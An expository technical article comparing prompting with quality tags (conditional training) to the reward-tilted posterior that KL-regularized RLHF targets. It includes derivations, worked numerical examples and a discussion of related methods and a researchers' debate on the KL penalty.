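# How closely prompting with a quality tag reproduces the target of KL-regularized RLHF

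## The two methods and the distributions they aim at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for making a language model produce text that people prefer. In a simpler method, which needs no reinforcement learning, developers tag good and bad text in the training data and later prompt the model with the good tag. Both methods start from a model's existing behavior and shift it toward text with a high score. Judging how closely the tag reproduces RLHF's target requires comparing probability distributions.

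### Language models as distributions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the probability of a whole text x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "slept" 0.05 after "The cat", then "The cat slept" has a probability of 0.0001, the product of the three. Training adjusts the network to make the texts in a large corpus as probable as possible, which amounts to predicting each next token well.

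A prompt fixes the opening tokens of a text, and the model generates the rest. Prompting therefore samples from the model's distribution over texts conditional on that opening. A tag placed before a text is a one-token prompt.

The product formula converts between the probabilities of single tokens and those of complete texts. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) therefore treats a model as a single distribution π over whole texts, and we do the same here. The prior, or reference model, π₀ is the distribution before any reward or tag is applied. For a chatbot, x is the answer, and every distribution is conditional on the user's question, which we omit from the notation.

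Comparing two such distributions takes a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over texts drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

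Suppose only two texts exist, one polite and one rude. The prior gives each a probability of 0.5, and a new model gives the polite one 0.9. Then KL(new, prior) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. If the new model never writes the rude text, KL(new, prior) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but KL(prior, new) is infinite because the prior sometimes produces a text that the new model never does. The direction matters a good deal here because tags can rule texts out entirely.

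### RLHF

RLHF needs a reward r(x), a number that measures how good text x is. Nobody can write down a formula for what people like, so developers collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A person can also rank several answers at once, which gives a comparison for every pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, derived its comparisons from such rankings.

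Developers then fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer text a to text b is

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A one-point lead in reward means that people prefer response a about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction.

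In the last step the developers take a copy π of the prior and train it to maximise

J(π) = E_{x∼π}[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the texts the model writes, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The model generates texts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applies the penalty to each text, so the algorithm uses r(x) − β · ln( π(x)/π₀(x) ) in place of r(x). If β = 0.1 and the new model makes a text ten times as probable as the prior did, the text's score falls by 0.23.

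One reason for the penalty is that the reward model is imperfect, and a model optimized too hard for its score starts to produce nonsense. Korbak adds that even with a flawless reward, the best strategy without the penalty would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time. Researchers have observed such losses of variety and fluency in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

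Suppose the polite text has a reward of 1, the rude text has a reward of 0, and β = 1. A model that stays at the prior scores 0.50. A model that is always polite gets the full reward minus a KL penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31. Being polite 90% of the time scores 0.53, and the highest possible score, 0.62, comes from being polite about 73% of the time. In general, the optimum is the reward-tilted posterior π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

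According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this kind of KL penalty as of 2026. RLHF is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training. Others include imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

### Conditional training

The tagging method goes by the name of conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied it from the very start of a model's training:

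1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code, and score every segment. Their scores came from a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information, and a program that checks Python style.
2. Choose a threshold t. Insert a "good" token before each segment whose reward is at least t, and a "bad" token before every other segment.
3. Train a language model on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction.
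4. To generate, supply the "good" token and let the model continue.

They got substantially better results from tagging segments than from tagging whole documents. The math is easier with one tag per text, and little of the argument depends on the difference.

Conditional training keeps the bad text that filtering would remove, so the model can still learn facts and language from a toxic page. A tag marks each page as good or bad. When prompted with the good tag, small models (124 million parameters) trained this way produced up to ten times less undesirable text than models trained without tags.

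Nothing in the third step maximises a reward. The network simply fits the joint distribution of tags and texts, and the good tag then selects one conditional distribution out of it. By Bayes' rule that distribution is

p(x | good) = π₀(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here π₀ is the distribution of the training text, p(good | x) is the probability that text x receives the tag, and p(good) is the share of all text that has the tag. The tagged model and the RLHF optimum therefore both reweight a prior, the first by p(good | x) and the second by exp(r(x)/β). Under the threshold rule above, p(good | x) is 1 for texts that reach t and 0 for the rest, but developers could also assign the tag at random, with a higher probability for better texts.

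### Where the tags came from

Tags were used to control the kind of text a model writes before they were used for human preferences. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, starting each sequence with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. The model learned p(x | c), the distribution of text given code c. Reviews also carried their star rating, an early quality tag. Prompting for a review with a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

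Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to rank sources by how likely each was to have produced a given text. They gave all sources equal prior weight instead of using the corpus's own proportions, because the largest sources otherwise dominated the ranking.

A similar idea appeared in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. An ordinary agent learns to predict rewards and then picks actions with high predicted rewards. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the agent the reward as a command instead. If an agent once earned seven points in twenty steps, it trains to repeat those actions on the command "seven points in twenty steps", and a user can later ask for more points. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) likewise relies on the observation that a poor run is a correct example of what to do when asked for a poor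 result.

Schmidhuber added a second command, "more than this reward". For training, he paired past behaviour with this command, setting the reward to a half, three quarters or seven eighths of what the behaviour had earned. The command is effectively a threshold tag with a threshold that the user can change.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the link to language models explicit by using a GPT-style network as the agent. It placed the desired return (the sum of future rewards) before each state and action, and described these return tokens as a prompt. To test whether the agent was merely imitating the best part of its data, the paper compared it with plain imitators trained on the top 10, 25 and 40 percent of the data, ranked by return, and on all of it. In most environments the Decision Transformer did about as well as the best of these imitators. A threshold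 tag likewise keeps only the top slice of a prior, so the comparison suggests that return conditioning behaved much like a cutoff in these tasks.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) treats one trained network as a family of agents, one for each return a user might request.

Korbak and his co-authors acknowledged this ancestry in a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They remarked there that RLHF can also count as conditioning, though it is much less clear what the model is conditioned on. The formula for π* partly clarifies this and allows a direct comparison.

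### The question, and three ways to get a different answer

Take one prior π₀, one reward r and one coefficient β. How far is p(x | good) from π*?

In the two-text example, how closely tagging matches the RLHF target depends on β. If developers tag only the polite text, the target distribution for the tagged model gives that text a probability of 100%. With β = 1, the RLHF target π* gives it 73%, and KL(tagged, π*) is 0.31 nats. With β = 0.2, π* gives it 99.3%, and the divergence falls below 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(π*, tagged), is infinite for both values of β, because π* still gives the rude text some probability while the tagged distribution gives it none.

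Those figures compare theoretical targets. Two real models can also differ for other reasons, so it helps to separate three sources of difference.

KL-regularized RLHF aims to weight texts by exp(r(x)/β), while prompting with a quality tag aims to weight them by p(good | x). These targets would differ even with unlimited data and perfect training, and the size of the difference can be calculated algebraically. Korbak argues for considering what to target separately from how to approximate it, because training can reach a target that misrepresents what people want, or miss one that was well chosen.

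Korbak shows that maximising the RLHF objective J(π) is the same as minimising KL(π, π*), an average over texts that the model writes. Next-token training minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the data to the model. The direction would make no difference if the network could represent its target exactly and training ran to the end, because both divergences reach zero at the same place. Real networks don't match their targets exactly, and the direction affects how they miss. RLHF heavily penalises a model for writing text that the target makes improbable, but only lightly for leaving out some kinds of good text. Next-token training penalises omissions heavily and stray probability elsewhere less heavily. If two texts are equally likely under the target and the model only ever writes one of them, the divergence is 0.69 nats in RLHF's direction and infinite in the other.

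The two methods also usually start from different priors. In conditional training, the prior is the corpus the developers tagged. Korbak and colleagues used a sample of either web text and other documents or Python files. In RLHF, according to Lambert, the reference model is most often a model already trained to follow instructions, though it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. This difference can outweigh the other two. For example, 1% of relevant passages in a corpus might answer a question directly, while an instruction-following model might do so 90% of the time. If direct answers get a reward of 1, all other answers get 0, and β = 1, the same formula for π* gives 2.7% direct answers with the first prior and 96% with the second.

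Comparing a tagged web-text model with a finished chatbot would therefore reveal very little about tags. Developers can remove most of this difference by tagging and training on texts that the reference model wrote, so that the corpus is a sample from π₀.

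## Why the optimum of KL-regularized RLHF is a Bayesian posterior

A few lines of algebra give the formula for π* and show exactly how much lower the objective is for any other policy. The formula is also an instance of Bayes' rule if we imagine observing that a text is "optimal". Researchers disagree about how much this Bayesian interpretation justifies.

### The derivation

Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over texts drawn from π, so they fit into one sum:

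J(π) = Σₓ π(x) · [ r(x) − β · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ]

Take out a factor of −β. Since r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β), it can join the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σₓ π(x) · ln( π(x) / [ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ] )

The products in the square brackets do not generally sum to one. Call their sum Z:

Z = Σₓ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Dividing each product by Z gives a proper distribution, π*, so the bracket equals Z · π*(x). Substituting this gives

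J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative (Gibbs' inequality) and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, with a score of β · ln Z, and any other distribution π scores β · KL(π, π*) lower. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human comparisons without reinforcement learning, builds on the same derivation. When the texts are answers to questions, Z depends on the question but not on the model being trained.

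Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. The prior gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z ≈ 2.15. Dividing by Z gives π* ≈ 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C has the highest reward, but B is the most probable answer because its prior probability is three times C's.

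The best possible score is ln 2.15, or about 0.77. A model that stays at the prior scores 0.50, and one that always answers C scores 2 − ln 10, or about −0.30. Because the objective is nearly flat around its peak, a model that gives each answer a probability of one third scores 0.76, within about 1% of the best score, even though it answers A 33% of the time instead of the optimal 28%.

### What β does

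Dividing π*(a) by π*(b) removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.72 at β = 1 and by 7.39 at β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the odds unchanged. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the prior. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, contrast this property with a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. Even the theoretical optimum of that method can make common correct answers more dominant over rare ones.

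For the three answers, β has the following effect:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(π*, π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

As β grows, the factors exp(r/β) all approach 1 and π* approaches the prior. π* concentrates on the answer with the highest reward as β shrinks toward zero. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they share all the probability in proportion to their prior probabilities. For example, if B also had a reward of 2, the limit would be 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

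When β is exactly zero, every mixture of B and C scores the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses this for rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. Infinitely many distributions always give right answers, and they all earn the same reward. As the weight β on the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the one closest to the prior, which is the prior conditioned on the answer being right.

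### When the optimum exists

The derivation works only if Z is finite. Z is always finite with three answers, and Dymetman notes that an upper bound on the reward keeps it finite even with infinitely many texts. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) also requires the average reward and the KL divergences to be finite.

If the reward has no upper limit, an optimum may not exist. Suppose there is one text of each length n, the prior writes it with probability 1/2ⁿ, and its reward is n. A model that always writes the text of length n scores n · (1 − β · ln 2). If β is below about 1.44, this score grows without limit as n increases, so no distribution is best and Z is infinite. At β = 2, Z is about 4.7 and the optimum exists. Heavy-tailed rewards can also leave no optimum, because very high scores are not rare enough under the prior.

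### The optimality variable

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of x by a likelihood, the probability of some observation given x, and rescales the results to sum to one. In π*, exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood, but we still need to specify the observation.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) attaches a yes-or-no variable O to every step of an agent's behaviour, where O = 1 means that the step is optimal. He defines the probability that O = 1 as the exponential of the step's reward, and grants that this may look "peculiar and arbitrary". The product of these probabilities over all the steps is the exponential of the total reward. The distribution over what the agent did, given that every step was optimal, then has the same form as π*. This approach is called control as inference.

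For a whole text, the definition is

p(O = 1 | x) = exp( (r(x) − r_max) / β )

where r_max is the highest possible reward. Subtracting it keeps the probability from exceeding one, and it cancels when Z rescales the result. Some researchers leave it out, which *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) describes as harmless for the inference itself.

In the example, the likelihoods are 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. If we draw answers from the prior and keep each one with probability equal to its likelihood, we keep about 29% of them, and the shares of A, B and C among those are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. This procedure produces exactly the target distribution of KL-regularized RLHF.

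Levine's prior over actions is uniform, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness. RLHF uses a pretrained language model as the prior instead. In Levine's general setting, chance can affect the result of an action, as it does in many control tasks, and conditioning on success can then make good luck look more likely than it is. Text generation avoids this problem because choosing a token always just adds it to the text so far.

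### The objective as a lower bound

The 29% of draws that survive have a name in statistics. The overall probability of an observation, here p(O = 1) = Σₓ π₀(x) · p(O = 1 | x), is the evidence. For any distribution π that covers the same texts,

ln p(O = 1) = ln Σₓ π(x) · [ π₀(x) · p(O = 1 | x) / π(x) ] ≥ Σₓ π(x) · ln[ π₀(x) · p(O = 1 | x) / π(x) ]

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Substituting the definition of p(O = 1 | x) turns the right-hand side into (J(π) − r_max)/β. So the RLHF objective, shifted and rescaled by constants, is a lower bound on the log evidence.

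The gap between the log evidence and the bound is KL(π, π*). In the example, the log evidence is −1.23. The bound is −1.50 when π equals the prior and −1.23 when π = π*. Adjusting π to raise such a bound is called variational inference. Statisticians use it when they cannot compute a posterior directly, as with a language model, where computing Z would mean summing over every possible text.

### The case for the KL penalty

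Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty has a principled role beyond stopping a model from degenerating. In their view, fine-tuning updates a prior using evidence about what people prefer, and the penalty is how the prior enters the objective.

They support this by comparing methods. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning collapses the model onto a few texts. Generative distributional control, which trains a model toward an explicit target by minimising KL(target, model), is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet its results are comparable to those of RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

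The comparison is good evidence that matching a distribution is enough to prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that a KL penalty is the right remedy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure. Its remedy divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, which trains the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, whatever the prior. The KL penalty then becomes an optional way to pull the model back toward the prior.

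Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They do not explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π, π₀) in RLHF experiments at Anthropic. The formula for π* implies such a curve close to the prior, where the gain in reward is about √(2 · KL) times the standard deviation of reward under the prior. But this curve relates the optima for different values of β, and a single training run need not pass through them.

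Their separation of the target from the method used to approximate it is more useful in practice. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target. If a chatbot must never swear, developers can multiply the prior by 0 for texts that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of the clean texts unchanged. They can then approximate the target by training a network, or by filtering or reweighting the outputs of the existing model.

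*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) takes the second route for models that outsiders can use but not retrain. Its method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, and a small separate model predicts how much more reward each will earn. At intervals, the method drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones. If the predictions are accurate, the distribution of the weighted runs approaches π* as the number of runs grows. In simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are better evidence that the method finds high rewards than that it reproduces π*, because the experiments could keep just the best run, and the small model learned to predict average future reward instead of the exponential average that the theory requires.

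### Is the posterior the right goal?

When the argument appeared on an online forum, Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, objected to the goal itself. He thought a model should often settle on the single output that looks best given its beliefs. If someone wants ten different drafts, he argued, the reward can include variety. He preferred to capture more accurately what people care about and then optimise that, and he saw staying close to web text as a shortcut until doing so becomes practical. He still thought the KL penalty was useful for keeping a model exploring and for slowing its changes so that the reward model can keep up.

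Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, thought it very important that RLHF produce a true conditional of the original model. He doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on questions as hard as whether an AI is telling the truth, and staying close to existing data limits the damage from unreliable feedback. He was also interested in models used to predict the world. A pretrained model is a predictor, and if RLHF only conditions it, feedback selects among its predictions without corrupting them.

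This depends largely on how far one trusts the reward. If C really is twice as good as B and the user needs one answer, choosing A 28% of the time is a loss, and Christiano is right. If C got its reward of 2 through a flaw in the reward model, the prior's low probability for C is useful protection. In his thesis, Korbak favours caution because nobody can be sure of having the right reward, and because staying near human writing could keep an AI's behaviour understandable to people. But human writing contains abuse and falsehoods, and staying near it preserves those too.

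Jacob Hilton, who has also worked on RLHF, suggested that the choice may matter little when developers optimise only lightly. A well-tuned algorithm that keeps each update small can work without a penalty for moving away from the prior.

### In what sense this is inference

Ordinary inference starts from something that happened, such as a positive medical test, and the likelihood describes how often it happens. In RLHF, developers assume O = 1 without observing it, and they choose its likelihood. The 0.34 that π* gives to C cannot be the probability that C is optimal, because anyone who knows the three rewards knows that C is the best answer.

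*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) shows that when an agent has to learn how its environment works, replacing the probability of being optimal with exponentiated reward can produce arbitrarily poor posteriors. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) found that this approach can fail even on very basic problems, because a good agent must also consider what it will learn from its actions. These objections don't invalidate the derivation of π* for a fixed reward model, but they are a reason not to treat π*'s probabilities as beliefs about which answer is best.

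Statisticians have similarly argued about replacing likelihoods with chosen losses. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) defended the practice as a coherent way to update beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish more sharply between a "belief posterior", which comes from a probability model of the data, and a "decision posterior", a deliberately random rule for choosing that is optimal for someone with certain preferences. π* is a decision posterior when its likelihood is invented.

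That classification explains why β is hard to set. A decision posterior has no probability model to fix the scale of its likelihood, so someone has to choose it. The classification also provides a different justification for the KL penalty. A person who cares only about average reward has no need to randomise, so the optimum is spread out only if leaving the prior is penalised. McAlinn and Takanashi consider a broad family of such penalties and require that, if two tasks have independent priors and their rewards add, the best choice for one should not depend on the other. Within that family, only KL divergence meets the requirement.

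This is not enough for Hubinger's hope, because with finitely many answers, any distribution over answers that the prior can produce is a posterior for some invented event. Always answering C, for example, amounts to conditioning on an event with likelihood 1 for C and 0 for every other answer. So knowing that a policy is a conditional of the predictor is informative only if the event means something. It does in an example from Korbak and colleagues, where r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. When β = 1, the likelihood exp(r(x)/β) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the prior's texts given that they are inoffensive. When β = 0.5, the likelihood is that probability squared, as if two independent readers had both found the text inoffensive.

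## When conditioning on a tag gives exactly the same distribution

Developers could turn the example of inoffensive text into a tagging scheme by marking each text as good with exactly the probability that it is inoffensive. A perfectly trained model prompted with the tag would then produce the same distribution that RLHF targets with that example's reward and β = 1.

### The matching condition

For a general reward, the two targets are

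p(x | good) = π₀(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Suppose they are equal. Dividing both by π₀(x), for any text the prior can produce, gives

p(good | x) = [ p(good) / Z ] · exp(r(x)/β)

The bracket does not depend on x, so p(good | x) must be proportional to exp(r(x)/β). This condition is also sufficient for the two distributions to match. If p(good | x) = c · exp(r(x)/β) for some constant c, then averaging over the prior gives p(good) = c · Z, and c cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving π*.

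Only the ratios between the tag's probabilities on different texts matter. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the tag must be 2.72 times as likely on B as on A, and 2.72 times as likely on C as on B. When the texts are answers to questions, c can differ between questions, so developers can tag answers to hard questions more generously.

Taking logarithms turns the condition into r(x) = β · ln p(good | x) + constant. Conditioning on any tag therefore gives exactly the target distribution for some reward, though perhaps not the one its developers intended. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, apply this to written comments. They sample responses from a reference model, collect a comment on each, and train the model to predict the response from the comment. Prompting with a favourable comment then targets the optimum of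 KL-regularized RL with β = 1, where the reward is the log probability of the response receiving that comment. If a reviewer would write "correct and compact" about one response 40% of the time and about another 10% of the time, the first response's implied reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Because a probability cannot exceed one, c can be at most exp(−r_max/β). If the reward has no upper limit, no positive c works, so an exact tag can be impossible even though π* exists. This happens at β = 2 in the earlier example where a text of length n earns a reward of n, because Z is finite but exp(n/2) grows without limit.

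### Rejection sampling moved into the labels

Choosing the largest possible c gives a probabilistic tag whose probability equals the likelihood of the optimality variable:

p(good | x) = exp( (r(x) − r_max) / β )

A text with the maximum reward always gets the tag, and every other text gets it by chance. Take a corpus of 1,000 answers drawn from the prior, with β = 1:

| Answer | Number in corpus | Tagging probability | Expected number tagged | Share of tagged answers |
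|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.135 | 81 | 0.28 |
| B | 300 | 0.368 | 110 | 0.38 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.34 |

The last column is π*. The share of the corpus with the tag is p(good) = Z · exp(−r_max/β), or about 29%.

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. To sample from a distribution q using draws from p, they find a bound M on the ratio q(x)/p(x) and accept each draw with probability q(x) / (M · p(x)). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers use the same name for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n sampling generally produces a different distribution.

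*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) derives the acceptance probability exp((r − r_max)/β) for π* and uses it to select answers for preference training. With a tag, developers make the same random decision but keep the rejected texts and record the decision in the tag. The network learns the distribution of the accepted texts, so it needs no rejection step at generation.

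The share of accepted text shrinks as β decreases. For the three answers, it is 75% at β = 5, 29% at β = 1 and 15% at β = 0.5, and it never falls below C's prior probability of 10%. With real text, the highest-scoring passage may be so rare that almost no text gets the tag. *Q-Probe* (2024) avoids this problem at generation by drawing a fixed number of answers and choosing one at random, weighted by exponentiated reward. Its distribution reaches π* only in the limit of infinite draws.

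Developers also rarely know r_max. Liu and colleagues estimate the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers per prompt, which can miss the best ones. Suppose developers think the maximum reward in the three-answer example is 1 and tag every answer with a reward of at least 1. B and C then always get the tag, and A gets it 37% of the time. The tagged distribution becomes 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, which gives C less than half its correct probability. In return, 62% of the corpus has the tag instead of 29%.

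### Tags from a logistic classifier

A classifier of good and bad text often has the form

p(good | x) = σ( (r(x) − t) / τ )

where t is the reward at which the tag has an even chance and τ controls how gradually the probability rises. Human comparisons can produce the same rule without a classifier. If people compare each text with a fixed reference text of reward t, and developers tag it when it wins, the Bradley–Terry model gives p(good | x) = σ(r(x) − t). In either case the tag must remain random. Tagging every text whose probability exceeds one half would produce a threshold tag.

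For rewards well below t, σ(z) is close to eᶻ, so conditioning on the tag is nearly an exponential tilt with β = τ. Well above t, nearly every text gets the tag, so the odds between these texts stay close to their prior values. The slope of ln p(good | x) with respect to reward is (1 − p(good | x))/τ, while matching π* requires a constant slope of 1/β. The effective β is therefore τ / (1 − p(good | x)), which is close to τ for texts that rarely get the tag, 2τ at r = t, and 100τ for texts that get it 99% of the time.

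With t = τ = 1, the tagging probabilities for A, B and C are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the tagged distribution is 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19. π* does not match this distribution for any value of β. Because the reward gaps are equal, π* multiplies the odds of B against A and the odds of C against B by the same factor, while the tag multiplies the first by 1.86 and the second by only 1.46. On the RLHF objective with β = 1, the tagged distribution scores 0.70, compared with 0.77 for π* and 0.50 for the prior.

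Raising t improves the match by moving all three answers onto the exponential part of the curve. At t = 5 the distribution is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same as π* to two decimal places. But only 1.4% of the corpus then gets the tag, compared with 29% for the exponential tag.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) change the reward so that the distribution conditioned on "good" becomes the target of RLHF. If a good answer is one that people would prefer to a reference answer with reward r_ref, the reward to use is ln σ(r − r_ref). For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the rewards of sampled answers to the same prompt.

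Wang and colleagues consider the flattening at the top an advantage because they doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell apart two answers that both nearly always beat the reference. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by about 1.01.

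Adding the transformed rewards for two qualities also corresponds to asking for both tags at once, if the judgements are independent. An answer with a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless has an 81% chance of being both. An answer with chances of 45% and 99% has only a 45% chance of being both, even though the raw rewards add up to the same total for each answer. In experiments with a small language model, transformed rewards gave better results than raw rewards at the same distance from the prior, according to evaluator models not used in training. So a logistic tag may sometimes be preferable to an exact copy of RLHF's target, particularly when the highest rewards are unreliable.

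### What an inexact tag still achieves

A tag does not have to match π* to improve on the prior. The gain in average reward from conditioning on the tag is

E[ r(x) | good ] − E[ r(x) ] = Cov( r(x), p(good | x) ) / p(good)

where the covariance is taken over the prior. It cannot be negative if the tag's probability never falls as reward rises. For the logistic tag above, average reward goes from 0.50 to 0.77. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Any non-negative, increasing function of an action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's average, gives a policy at least as good as the original. The KL-regularized optimum, however, requires the exponential function.

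Asking for one particular reward breaks this condition, because texts that exceed the request also become less likely. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, analyse such requests for control policies, using a bell-shaped likelihood centred on the requested value y:

exp( −(y − r)² / 2σ² ) ∝ exp( y·r / σ² ) · exp( −r² / 2σ² )

Here σ is the width of the bell curve. The first factor is an exponential tilt with β = σ²/y, but the second penalises large rewards. If a user asks for a reward of 1 in the three-answer example, with σ = 1, the answers' probabilities become 0.50, 0.41 and 0.08. C is the best answer, but its probability falls from 0.10 under the prior to 0.08. Guidance that contrasts two requests can cancel the second factor.

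### BRAIN's choice of likelihood

Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, define "good" in a way that makes conditioning match RLHF exactly. The Bradley–Terry model can give each text a positive strength g, so that people prefer a to b with probability g(a) / (g(a) + g(b)). Reward models set g(x) = exp(r(x)/γ), where γ is a scale. Pandey and colleagues use p(good | x) in place of the strength, which gives

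p(good | a) / p(good | b) = exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / γ )

This is the matching condition with β = γ, so their posterior equals π*. They train a network to imitate the posterior using weighted samples, because they consider that rejection sampling takes too much compute. Their method never attaches a tag to text.

BRAIN presents the equality as a consequence of the Bradley–Terry model, but it also depends on treating a strength as a probability. Comparisons alone cannot justify that step, because a logistic tag fits them equally well. If developers tag texts a and b independently with the logistic rule, using τ = 1, and exactly one of them gets the tag, the odds that it is a are exp(r(a) − r(b)), just as in Bradley–Terry. With B as the reference answer, the same preferences are compatible with a 34% share for C under BRAIN's definition and 19% under the definition of Wang and colleagues. BRAIN's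 definition is the right one for reproducing RLHF, but the alternative has a clearer everyday meaning, since a person can check whether one answer beats another.

### Rewards that only mark right and wrong

If the reward is 1 for right texts and 0 for wrong ones, the tag must be exp(1/β) times as likely on a right text as on a wrong one for the two distributions to match. Developers can do this by tagging all right texts and a random fraction exp(−1/β) of wrong ones, which is 37% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 0.2.

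If a share A of the prior's texts is right, the share under π* is

μ = A · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) )

The proportion of right texts is below 1 for every positive β, so RLHF's target always includes some wrong text. Dymetman calculates the β needed to make 90% of texts right. When A = 0.1, β is 0.23, and the corresponding tag would go to one in 81 wrong texts. When A = 0.5, β is 0.45, and the tag would go to one in nine wrong texts. When A = 0.9, 90% of the prior's texts are already right, so β is infinite and the tag would go to every wrong text.

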